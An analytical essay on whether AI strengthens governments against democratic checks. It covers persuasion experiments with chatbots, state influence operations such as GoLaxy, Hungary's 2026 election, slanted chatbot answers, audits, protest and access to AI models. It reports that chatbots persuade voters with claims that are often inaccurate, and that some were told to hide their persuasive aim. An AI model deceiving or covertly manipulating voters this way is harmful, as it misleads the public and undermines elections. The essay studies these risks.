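The evidence from China is more useful on speed. Police there bought more facial recognition within a quarter of unrest, so a government with money and willing officials can begin expanding a surveillance system within months. It may not have to develop the technology, since Chinese companies that won security contracts after unrest became about three times as likely to start exporting, according to Beraja and colleagues. But a foreign buyer would get only the software. In China, the software worked best alongside cameras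 and desk officers, and judges could not stop the police from using it. An elected leader who still faced independent judges would have to deal with them first.

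## Can AI propaganda keep a government in power?

A leader who cannot find or frighten the whole opposition may still be able to beat it at the polls. Elections restrain a government only if voters learn what it has done and are willing to punish it, and AI could weaken this check in three ways. Chatbots could persuade individual voters that the government deserves to stay in power. Propagandists could publish so much AI-generated material that people miss reports of misconduct or stop believing them. Or the government could influence what popular chatbots say, so that voters who look for the facts get the government's version.

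Researchers know most about persuasion, because they can test it in experiments. The evidence on flooding comes mainly from real campaigns, where AI's effect is hard to separate from other influences.

### How persuasive chatbots are

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them, then rated the statement again. On average, opinions moved about 9 points further than in a control group.

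The models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with checkable claims. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, which weakens scenarios like Rozenshtein's, where a government persuades people by writing each of them a different message. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by about 16 points, but almost 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

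The researchers also made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o by training a second model to choose the best of at least 12 draft replies at each turn. An opposition party could afford to do the same, so a government might not keep an advantage just by having bigger models.

People seem to change their minds less easily about candidates than about policies. In an experiment published in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), the conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 or 3 points out of 100. Someone who moves from 20 to 23 still prefers the other candidate, so this doesn't mean that 2 or 3% of people changed their vote. But the effect is larger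 than political advertising usually achieves. A similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs found effects of more than 10 points. Lin and colleagues also found that chatbots could shift preferences before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

Newer AI models are more persuasive than human-made campaign advertisements. In early 2025, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. A year later, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that they were more persuasive. In that study, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by about 20 percentage points, compared with about 14 for a video advertisement.

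*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled persuaders competing for cash prizes. The AI beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. Its advantage seems to come from writing more. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced almost 300 words nearly instantly. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it only tied with the debaters.

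Participants could barely tell when the AI's claims were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims persuaded them about as well as accurate ones. A government with a bad record might therefore lose little by having its chatbots make things up, at least until the press reported it.

A government may also need its existing supporters to turn out. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, talking to a chatbot made them almost 20 percentage points more likely to sign. The chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign, and the effect on signing was mainly among people who already agreed. So AI might help a government more by mobilizing its supporters than by converting its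 critics. But signing a petition at the end of a paid survey is much easier than going to vote, and none of these experiments measured turnout.

### Why the effect may shrink in a real campaign

Much of the effect wears off. About a third of the shift toward Harris or Trump remained after a month, as did 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect on British policy opinions. In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the contest with debaters and canvassers again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too little to distinguish from zero. A government that relied on such conversations would have to hold them shortly before the vote or keep repeating them.

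A government using a chatbot for propaganda would also have to get people to talk to it. The persuasion experiments paid participants, but a campaign has to compete with everything else on people's phones. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2025 with Facebook and Instagram advertisements offering a dollar for a conversation with a political chatbot. Fewer than 1% of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement sent the chatbot at least two messages. They estimated that showing it to 130 million Americans would win about 57,000 votes, or 0.04% of the people reached.

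The same paper estimates that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for ordinary video advertising. This comparison favors the chatbot because it assumes that chatbots would work as well in a real campaign as in an experiment, but that advertisements would keep only 1% of their experimental effect. The median expert whom Chen and colleagues consulted expected advertisements to keep 14%, which would lower the cost of ordinary advertising to about $7 per voter persuaded.

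Rival chatbots would reduce the effect further. In these experiments, the chatbot argued unopposed. During a campaign, a voter who heard the government's case from one chatbot could hear the opposition's from another, and the two might largely cancel out. Chatbots can also become less persuasive when people learn that they were told to persuade. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy, and it moved their opinions by 12.6 points. Telling participants that it was an AI made no difference, because nearly all of them had already worked that out. But when they also saw its instructions to persuade them and to hide that aim, the effect halved to 6.3 points, and they wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it.

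An independent electoral commission could require that kind of disclosure from every party, but a government trying to escape democratic checks probably wouldn't impose it on itself.

### What GoLaxy claims and what it has achieved

GoLaxy is the best-documented company selling AI propaganda to a state. A research institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded it in 2010. Two Vanderbilt University researchers, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, found 399 pages of its documents, which became public in August 2025. The documents describe a "GoPro Intelligent Propaganda System," according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). Defense One (2025) reports that GoLaxy seems to have worked with senior figures in China's intelligence services, party and armed forces, but that nobody has publicly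 confirmed direct government control.

GoLaxy's system is supposed to build a profile of an individual and then create a fake persona to influence that person. Goldstein told The Record that earlier campaigns had aimed at broad types, such as single mothers in Michigan. The greater precision may add little persuasive power, judging by the small effect of personalization in the British experiments. It could be more useful for making fake accounts hard to detect.

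The AI Incident Database (2025), which collects reports of harm from AI, lists three alleged campaigns:

- In 2020, GoLaxy tracked 180,000 Twitter accounts in Hong Kong to counter opposition to a new national security law.
- In 2022 and 2023, it used fake Facebook accounts to amplify praise for China's strict COVID policy.
- Before Taiwan's election in January 2024, it recommended messages to weaken the governing Democratic Progressive Party.

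Goldstein and Benson went further in an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), writing that such propaganda was "already reshaping how public opinion can be manipulated." The documents are good evidence of what the company wanted to sell and fairly good evidence that it tried some of it, but poor evidence that it worked, since companies have reason to exaggerate to their customers. China relaxed its COVID rules after mass protests, despite the praise. In Taiwan, the Democratic Progressive Party kept the presidency but lost its majority in the legislature, which doesn't show whether GoLaxy's advice mattered.

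Other Chinese efforts seem to have achieved little. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes how the company banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts in 2026. One group had produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. According to HNGN's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to inflame U.S. tech debates, OpenAI says* (2026), OpenAI said the campaigns had little real-world reach. AI can write a thousand comments at almost no cost, but people still have to see them. OpenAI can only catch accounts that use its own models, though, so more successful campaigns may have gone unnoticed.

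### Hungary's 2026 election

Viktor Orbán's government had much better access to its audience than GoLaxy had in Taiwan. The Elephant's *Viktor Orbán's election loss shows the limits of his propaganda machine* (2026) calls Hungary an "information autocracy," where the ruling party controls access to news and political discussion. Yet on 12 April 2026, Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won 53% of the vote and 138 of the 199 seats, according to the preliminary results in PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026). Turnout was a record 79.5%, and Orbán conceded that night.

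Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had used AI heavily. *Hungary's 2026 election*, from EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, describes an attempt to flood public debate with emotionally charged AI-generated content. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory reports that campaigns used AI-generated videos and private Facebook groups to get around limits on political advertising. Experts it cites attributed at least 90% of the disinformation to domestic sources, mainly Fidesz. There were also fabricated news stories and a fabricated party platform, which don't require AI.

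In the final week of the campaign, Fidesz politicians posted two and a half times as often as Tisza's but received 3.5 million fewer reactions, according to EDMO's *Before and after the Hungarian elections*. *Why state-sponsored disinformation can fail*, by the Budapest research institute Political Capital, contrasts Fidesz's staged, repetitive posts with Tisza's livestreams and replies to comments. The government's main message was that the opposition would drag Hungary into war. But the share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026, and 62% rejected the claim that Ukraine and the West were trying to pull the country into war.

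AI-made videos may have cost Fidesz some support. In a Political Capital survey, 90% of respondents called the use of such videos in politics unacceptable. But people don't always vote according to such opinions, and nobody has isolated the videos' effect on the election result.

In Hungary's previous election, in April 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, Fidesz won about 54% of the vote and two-thirds of the seats with a similar message about war. It also had an advantage in online advertising that it had partly lost by 2026. In earlier campaigns, Fidesz and its allies bought so many online ads that Hungarians could hardly watch a YouTube video without seeing one, according to Tech Policy Press' *Orbán's Hungary defeat shows disinformation is not a political magic trick*. Major platforms then banned political advertising. Fidesz found ways around the ban on Facebook, but the total volume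 fell considerably.

So Fidesz won without generative AI and lost with it. The loss is strong evidence that AI propaganda cannot guarantee victory, even for a government that dominates the media. It is much weaker evidence that the propaganda had no effect, because Fidesz might have lost by more without it. The opposition also had a new leader in 2026, and voters had lived under Orbán for another four years. And Fidesz mostly used AI to make videos and posts, so the election was not much of a test of the long conversations that worked well in experiments.

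### Silencing rivals may matter more than persuading voters

Tisza could still reach Hungarians online, and a government that could prevent this might need much less persuasive AI. Suppose that the government reaches a share g of voters and gains a net a percentage points of the vote among them. The opposition reaches a share o and gains b points. If the effects simply add up, the government's overall gain is

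ga − ob

The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Situation | Government's reach (g) | Opposition's reach (o) | Government's effect (a) | Opposition's effect (b) | Government's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides use ordinary AI | 50% | 40% | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Both sides get better AI | 50% | 40% | 4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Only the government gets better AI | 50% | 40% | 4 | 2 | 1.2 |
| The government silences most of the opposition | 50% | 5% | 2 | 2 | 0.9 |

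Doubling everyone's persuasive power hardly helps the government. The government gains far more if it alone has the better AI, or if it has the same AI as its rivals but stops them from being heard. Keeping a better AI from rivals may be hard, since a small free model can become very persuasive with modest training. Governments already know how to silence critics, as V-Dem's censorship figures show.

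Even the larger gains in the table are only about one percentage point. That could decide a close election, but if Tisza had lost 1.2 points in April 2026, it would still have won a majority of the vote. The formula also leaves out that silencing rivals can keep damaging news from voters. If no newspaper reports that a minister stole public money, the government doesn't have to persuade anyone to forgive the theft.

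### What chatbots tell voters

People who cannot find independent news might ask a chatbot instead. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports that 15% of 1,892 registered American voters polled in May 2026 planned to get political information from chatbots. That is far more than the fewer than 1% who took up the paid offer on Facebook and Instagram. A government that could slant the chatbots' answers would not have to get anyone to start a conversation, and voters asking their own questions might not suspect that someone was trying to persuade them.

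Chatbots could instead undercut state media. A chatbot trained on text from around the world may give users information about a scandal that national television ignores. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot that could draw on the official guide to the state's 2024 ballot measures. These voters answered detailed questions better and were less overconfident than those who used an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot had no clear effect on how they voted or whether they reported voting. If a captured electoral commission had written a slanted guide, the chatbot would probably have repeated the slant.

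Government control of the press can also affect large commercial chatbots, because they learn from published text and often search the web for recent events. If a government closed independent newspapers while its own outlets published freely, chatbots would have less independent reporting to draw on. This would probably matter more in Hungarian, which few people outside the region write, than in English or Spanish. A scandal that no reporter had uncovered would be missing from chatbots' answers in any language.

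A government can also pressure AI companies. China requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values," and the Chinese company DeepSeek's app avoids questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. An elected leader facing independent courts could not easily impose such a rule, but might threaten a company's contracts or market access. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI companies can tilt a political contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the models. A leader who won over two or three of these companies could influence more conversations than a propaganda ministry could.

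There is no good evidence yet that an elected government has kept itself in power by slanting a chatbot's answers. Such a slant would be harder to notice than Fidesz's videos, because each voter sees only their own conversation. Reporters could still expose a consistent slant by asking a chatbot the same questions every week and publishing the answers. But a government could make the slant harder to catch by limiting it to the last few days before a vote.

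## Do exposure and protest still restrain a government?

Reporters who caught a government slanting a chatbot's answers before an election would still need someone to act on the story. A court would have to convict, a legislature open an inquiry, an employer dismiss someone, or voters change their minds. The argument that AI helps critics depends on this step, but AI helps with it much less than with the investigation.

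A politician thinking of breaking a rule might consider the chance of being punished, which is the chance of being found out multiplied by the chance that exposure leads to punishment. Suppose investigators uncover 10% of abuses and courts or voters punish half of those, so the chance of punishment is 5%. AI then helps investigators uncover 30%, but the government has meanwhile gained control of the prosecutors, and only a tenth of the exposed cases lead to punishment. The chance of punishment falls to 3%.

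### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003, Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Ten to 15 auditors spent about ten days in each place, checking accounts and inspecting public works. In one town, they found that a firm had charged 5 million reais for a road that should have cost about 1 million. The firm had also given the mayor's family an apartment. The government put a summary of each audit online and sent the findings to prosecutors and the media.

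The lottery let researchers measure the effect of exposure. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) compared 373 municipalities whose mayors could seek re-election in October 2004, some audited before the vote and others after it. On average, mayors audited before the vote were 3.6 percentage points less likely to be re-elected, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

But the average combined opposite effects. Voters seem to have expected a little corruption, and they punished mayors who were more corrupt than that. Two violations lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points, and three lowered it by almost 14. In places with a local radio station, two violations lowered it by 11 points, and an audit that found no corruption raised it by 17. In the small city of Viçosa, a challenger publicized the audit on a large screen downtown and beat the mayor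 by 200 votes.

These estimates are not very precise. The 7-point and 14-point figures leave out 11 municipalities with more than five violations. With those included, the same kind of model gave an effect about half as large, which could have been due to chance. A more flexible model still found a clear effect at three violations. The lottery also didn't determine which towns had radio stations, so towns with stations may have differed from the others in other ways.

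*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) reports that auditors found about 8% less corruption in municipalities that had been audited before than in those being audited for the first time. An audit also made a later police crackdown or conviction 20% more likely, which meant roughly 30 extra cases on top of 140, mostly in municipalities with a judicial district. Mayors also seem to have learned from their neighbours' audits. Each additional audit of a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5% in towns with AM radio, but there was no such effect in towns without local media.

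Avis and colleagues modeled the choices of mayors and voters and attributed 72% of the fall in corruption to the threat of legal punishment. If they are right, mayors feared prosecutors more than voters. Exposure would then do less to restrain a leader who is eroding democratic checks, because courts and prosecutors are often among the first institutions such a leader captures. The auditors also worked for the federal government, which had little to fear from a report on a small-town mayor, whereas no higher level of government audits a president.

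Exposure did not reliably lead to officials losing their jobs either. Ferrali and Kim found in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* that senior officials stayed in office after the Brazilian audits even when the evidence of corruption was strong.

### Trials that found almost no effect

*Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports on a coordinated set of trials known as Metaketa. Research teams completed six, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. In the two months before an election, they gave randomly chosen voters accurate information about their politicians by leaflet, text message or video. Voters in Benin learned how active their legislator was, for example, and those in Brazil learned whether an auditor had rejected their mayor's accounts. The teams agreed on their methods before seeing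 any results and promised to publish whatever they found.

The information made almost no difference to how people said they had voted. Across 24,007 observations, support for the incumbent rose by 0.6 percentage points after good news and by 0.4 points after bad news, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. The results are consistent with bad news lowering an incumbent's support by up to about 3 points, but not much more. On average, the information also did not change what voters thought of politicians' honesty and effort.

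These findings conflict less with the Brazilian audits than they seem to. Ferraz and Finan's main results concern a mayor's chance of winning, which a small shift in votes can change a lot in a close race. Among mayors who ran again, an early audit lowered vote share by only about 3 percentage points on average, and that estimate is uncertain. The Metaketa trials could reliably detect only changes of about 5 points or more, so they could have missed an effect that small.

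Publicity may explain more of the difference. Radio stations and rival candidates broadcast the audits to whole towns, while the main Metaketa trials informed voters privately. People who read a leaflet alone don't know whether their neighbours have seen it, and no candidate has to answer for it in public. In three of the trials, researchers also gave people the information in public. Good news then had a large effect, though mostly in one trial, and bad news still had none. Publicity is therefore a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is fairly weak.

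The audits also carried a risk of legal action, which the leaflets did not. That difference and the role of radio suggest that AI will help critics more by giving evidence to prosecutors and broadcasters than by informing voters one at a time. A chatbot that privately checks a minister's claims for each user, as in Lionel Page's hopeful scenario, is more like a leaflet than a radio programme.

All this research concerns ordinary corruption and poor performance. Voters who punish theft may still accept an attack on a court, especially from a leader they like. Cebul (2025) notes in *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion* that Tunisia's president Kais Saied had clear public support when he suspended parliament in 2021. He did so openly, so better reporting would not have exposed much.

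### How often protest works

Protest can push a hesitant institution to act. In South Korea, mass demonstrations in 2016 led a reluctant parliament to impeach President Park Geun-hye, and protesters helped bring about the impeachment of President Yoon Suk Yeol after he tried to impose martial law in 2024. Cebul describes such protests as a backstop for courts, legislatures and electoral commissions.

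Protest has become a less reliable restraint on governments. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) examined mass campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that sought to remove a national leadership or win independence. It counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak. About 51% of the nonviolent campaigns that had ended were successful, but the rate fell from 65% in the 1990s to less than 34% after 2010. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab* reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 have failed. That is hard to reconcile with Chenoweth's figure unless the Lab defines success more strictly.

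Chenoweth also found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026) reanalyzed the influential book behind this comparison and concluded that the data do not show a clear advantage for nonviolence. This criticism concerns the comparison with violent campaigns, so it doesn't by itself cast doubt on the recent fall in success rates.

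Few of these campaigns were trying to stop an elected government from weakening a court. Pinckney and Trilling (2025), in *Breaking Down Pillars of Support for Democratic Backsliding*, studied a random sample of periods of erosion. Democracy was more likely to survive where there was civil resistance, but campaigns against erosion succeeded less often than campaigns against autocracies. *About Non-Cooperation*, a page by the American campaign group Free DC, cites an analysis of 35 cases. Countries stopped the erosion 51.7% of the time with a civil resistance movement and 7.5% of the time without one. No whole number of countries out of 35 gives 7.5%, so these figures are probably estimates from a statistical model. Some of the gap may exist because people are more willing to join a movement when they think it can win.

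Pinckney and Trilling found that activists had the most success winning over influential groups through quiet diplomacy and building relationships. It was particularly effective when people in those groups, such as businesspeople or members of the security forces, refused to cooperate with the government. AI could weaken this tactic, because a strike at the tax office has much less force if software can keep collecting taxes.

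### Crowds without organizations

Social media has so far helped organizers gather crowds quickly, but the resulting movements have often been poor at planning, negotiating or keeping up pressure. Governments could also use the same platforms to monitor them. Chenoweth found that average peak participation in nonviolent campaigns fell from 2.7% of a country's population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Chenoweth thinks changes in the movements explain their declining success better than smarter repression does, though the two are hard to separate because both happened as internet use spread.

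The protests led by young people in 2025 had similar strengths and weaknesses. Chenoweth and Cebul argue in *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (2026) that movements without formal leaders mobilize quickly and are hard to suppress completely, but struggle to contain violence or make believable promises in negotiations. A government has little reason to make concessions if nobody can promise that the protests will stop. In Madagascar, the army took power after protests against the president, and it was unclear whether the protesters would resist.

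In 2023, crowds in Tbilisi forced Georgia's government to withdraw a bill on "foreign agents," which would have restricted groups that received money from abroad. The government brought the bill back the next year and passed it despite new protests. Protesters need staying power because a government can reintroduce a bill as often as it likes, and they have to fill the streets each time.

AI could take over much of an organization's routine work, but it would be less help with trust. *Pillars of Protest*, from Norway's development agency Norad, reports that mass movements are more likely to succeed when they grow out of existing organizations or have their support. Unions and churches have members who already know one another and leaders who can speak for them. Better messaging tools also do not settle disagreements among opponents of democratic erosion. *Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy,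 2026) points out that these opponents often disagree about how urgent the danger is and how to respond.

### How governments hit back

A government that can cut off a watchdog's money or keep it in court doesn't have to refute its findings. Many attacks on the media and civil society look like ordinary regulation, and *Effective Strategies to Resist Democratic Backsliding* (2025) reports that they are often less severe than attacks on courts, legislatures and elections.

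Governments can easily target a watchdog group's funding. Russia passed a foreign agent law in 2012, and many governments have since copied it. India changed its rules on foreign contributions in ways that cut local groups off from donors abroad. AI makes investigations cheaper, so a watchdog might survive on a smaller budget, but it still needs a bank account, an office and people willing to sign their names to a report.

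Lawsuits and prosecutions take time as well as money. Turkey's president Recep Tayyip Erdoğan has used anti-terrorism laws against journalists. Even a weak libel claim can occupy a small newspaper's editor for months. AI could help the newspaper prepare its defence, but it could also help officials file more claims, and only the newspaper is likely to run out of money. A judge who quickly dismisses baseless cases would protect the newspaper better than AI would.

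Governments can also target sources. Cebul cites the use of Pegasus, spyware that can read a phone's contents, against activists, journalists and lawmakers in Mexico. If sources think a reporter's phone is unsafe, they may stop contacting the reporter, who will have fewer documents for AI to analyze.

An internet shutdown is much cruder. India has shut off the internet more often than any other country. A shutdown stops protesters from coordinating and reporters from publishing, and cuts both groups off from AI that runs in a company's data centre. A reporter could still run a small open-weight model on a laptop, but could not easily send anyone the results. Shutdowns also disrupt businesses and anger people who had taken no interest in politics, so a government can't keep one going for years, but a leader trying to seize control within days might need only a short one.

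### What stopped erosion in Poland, Brazil and Guatemala

Most democracies that decline break down, but many recover later. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports that most countries where democracy broke down in the past 30 years eventually reversed course. Nord and colleagues count ten countries in 2025 as "U-turns," meaning that democracy was improving soon after a decline.

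In Poland, the election of October 2023 stopped the decline. The governing party, Law and Justice, won the most votes but lost its majority to a group of opposition parties on a record turnout. Poles had known for years how the party treated the courts, and large crowds protested against this in 2017, yet it won again in 2019. To replace it, the opposition parties needed enough votes, a willingness to govern together, and a reasonably honest election, which Poland still had. Even then, presidents allied with Law and Justice could veto the new government's bills to repair the damage.

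Brazil relied on more checks. Jair Bolsonaro lost the 2022 election by less than two percentage points, after the electoral court defended the voting system against his claims of fraud. The commanders of the army and air force later testified that they had refused to join a plan to keep him in power. The supreme court convicted him in 2025. Exposure mattered a great deal at that stage, because prosecutors needed proof of what he and his allies had planned. But police used legal powers that newspapers don't have to get much of that proof, which came from seized phones and an aide who cooperated.

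In Guatemala, the reformer Bernardo Arévalo won the presidency in August 2023, and prosecutors then tried to suspend his party and overturn the result. Indigenous organizations led weeks of road blockades, foreign governments imposed sanctions, and the constitutional court ordered that the elected officials take office. Everyone already knew who had won, so the protesters made the result harder to ignore rather than revealing anything new. It probably helped that Indigenous communities had long-established leaders who could organize a blockade and keep it going.

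A lack of information was not the main obstacle in any of these countries, although Brazil's courts needed evidence to punish the people responsible. Three successes can't show how often this is true. Where a government has closed the independent press, voters may not know enough to object. Recoveries can also be temporary, and Nord and colleagues cite Zambia's as a fragile one.

### Who has the better AI

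A government may also have access to better AI than its critics. The size of this gap in late 2026 depends on the kind of AI.

| Kind of AI | Who can use it | What it means for critics |
|---|---|---|
| Models on general sale | Almost anyone who can pay | A newspaper can use the same model as a ministry |
| Versions for approved users | Organizations the developer accepts | A security agency may get abilities that a newsroom cannot |
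| Unreleased models | The developer and anyone it chooses | Critics may not know what they are up against |
| Open-weight models | Anyone with suitable computers | The developer cannot cut critics off, but the best of these models are some months behind |

A government's critics are at little disadvantage when they use AI to read documents or draft a lawsuit, but they are at a greater one in areas such as hacking. In November 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions, according to its announcement. Claude Fable 5.2 is on general sale with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Such limits make sense, since few people want criminals to have skilled help with hacking. But a newsroom might have to use weaker AI to protect its phones from spyware than a government agency uses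 to attack them.

A government could also get early access to an unreleased model through a friendly company, or press a company to drop a critic as a customer. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that a government can harshly punish an AI company for displeasing it. Open-weight models protect critics from being cut off, which may sometimes matter more to them than having the best model.

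The importance of a lead of a few months depends on how soon each side can put a new model to work. Suppose that critics get an equally good model L months after the government, that the government needs g months to start using its model, and that critics need c months to start using theirs. The government's head start is

L + c − g

If L is six months, a ministry that takes a year to buy and install the software starts five months after a newsroom that needs one month. But if a small team loyal to the leader skips the usual checks and starts in a month, while the newsroom takes three, the government gets an eight-month lead. These numbers are illustrative. Eight months would be a small part of the eight years Hungary took to become an electoral autocracy, but two-thirds of a capture that took one year. A short lead is therefore most dangerous if capture is rapid, as some people expect. The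 government might use the lead to replace election officials or win control of a court, and critics could not undo that just by getting the same model later.

Even with equal access to AI, a government would have an advantage over its critics. Police can search a home, seize a phone and arrest its owner, while a newspaper with the same model can only ask questions. Governments also hold tax returns, border records and medical files that critics cannot lawfully see, and a model can find far more in those than in published committee minutes.

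Freedom of information laws and court orders can give critics access to some government records. Both depend on officials handing over the files and on judges punishing those who don't.
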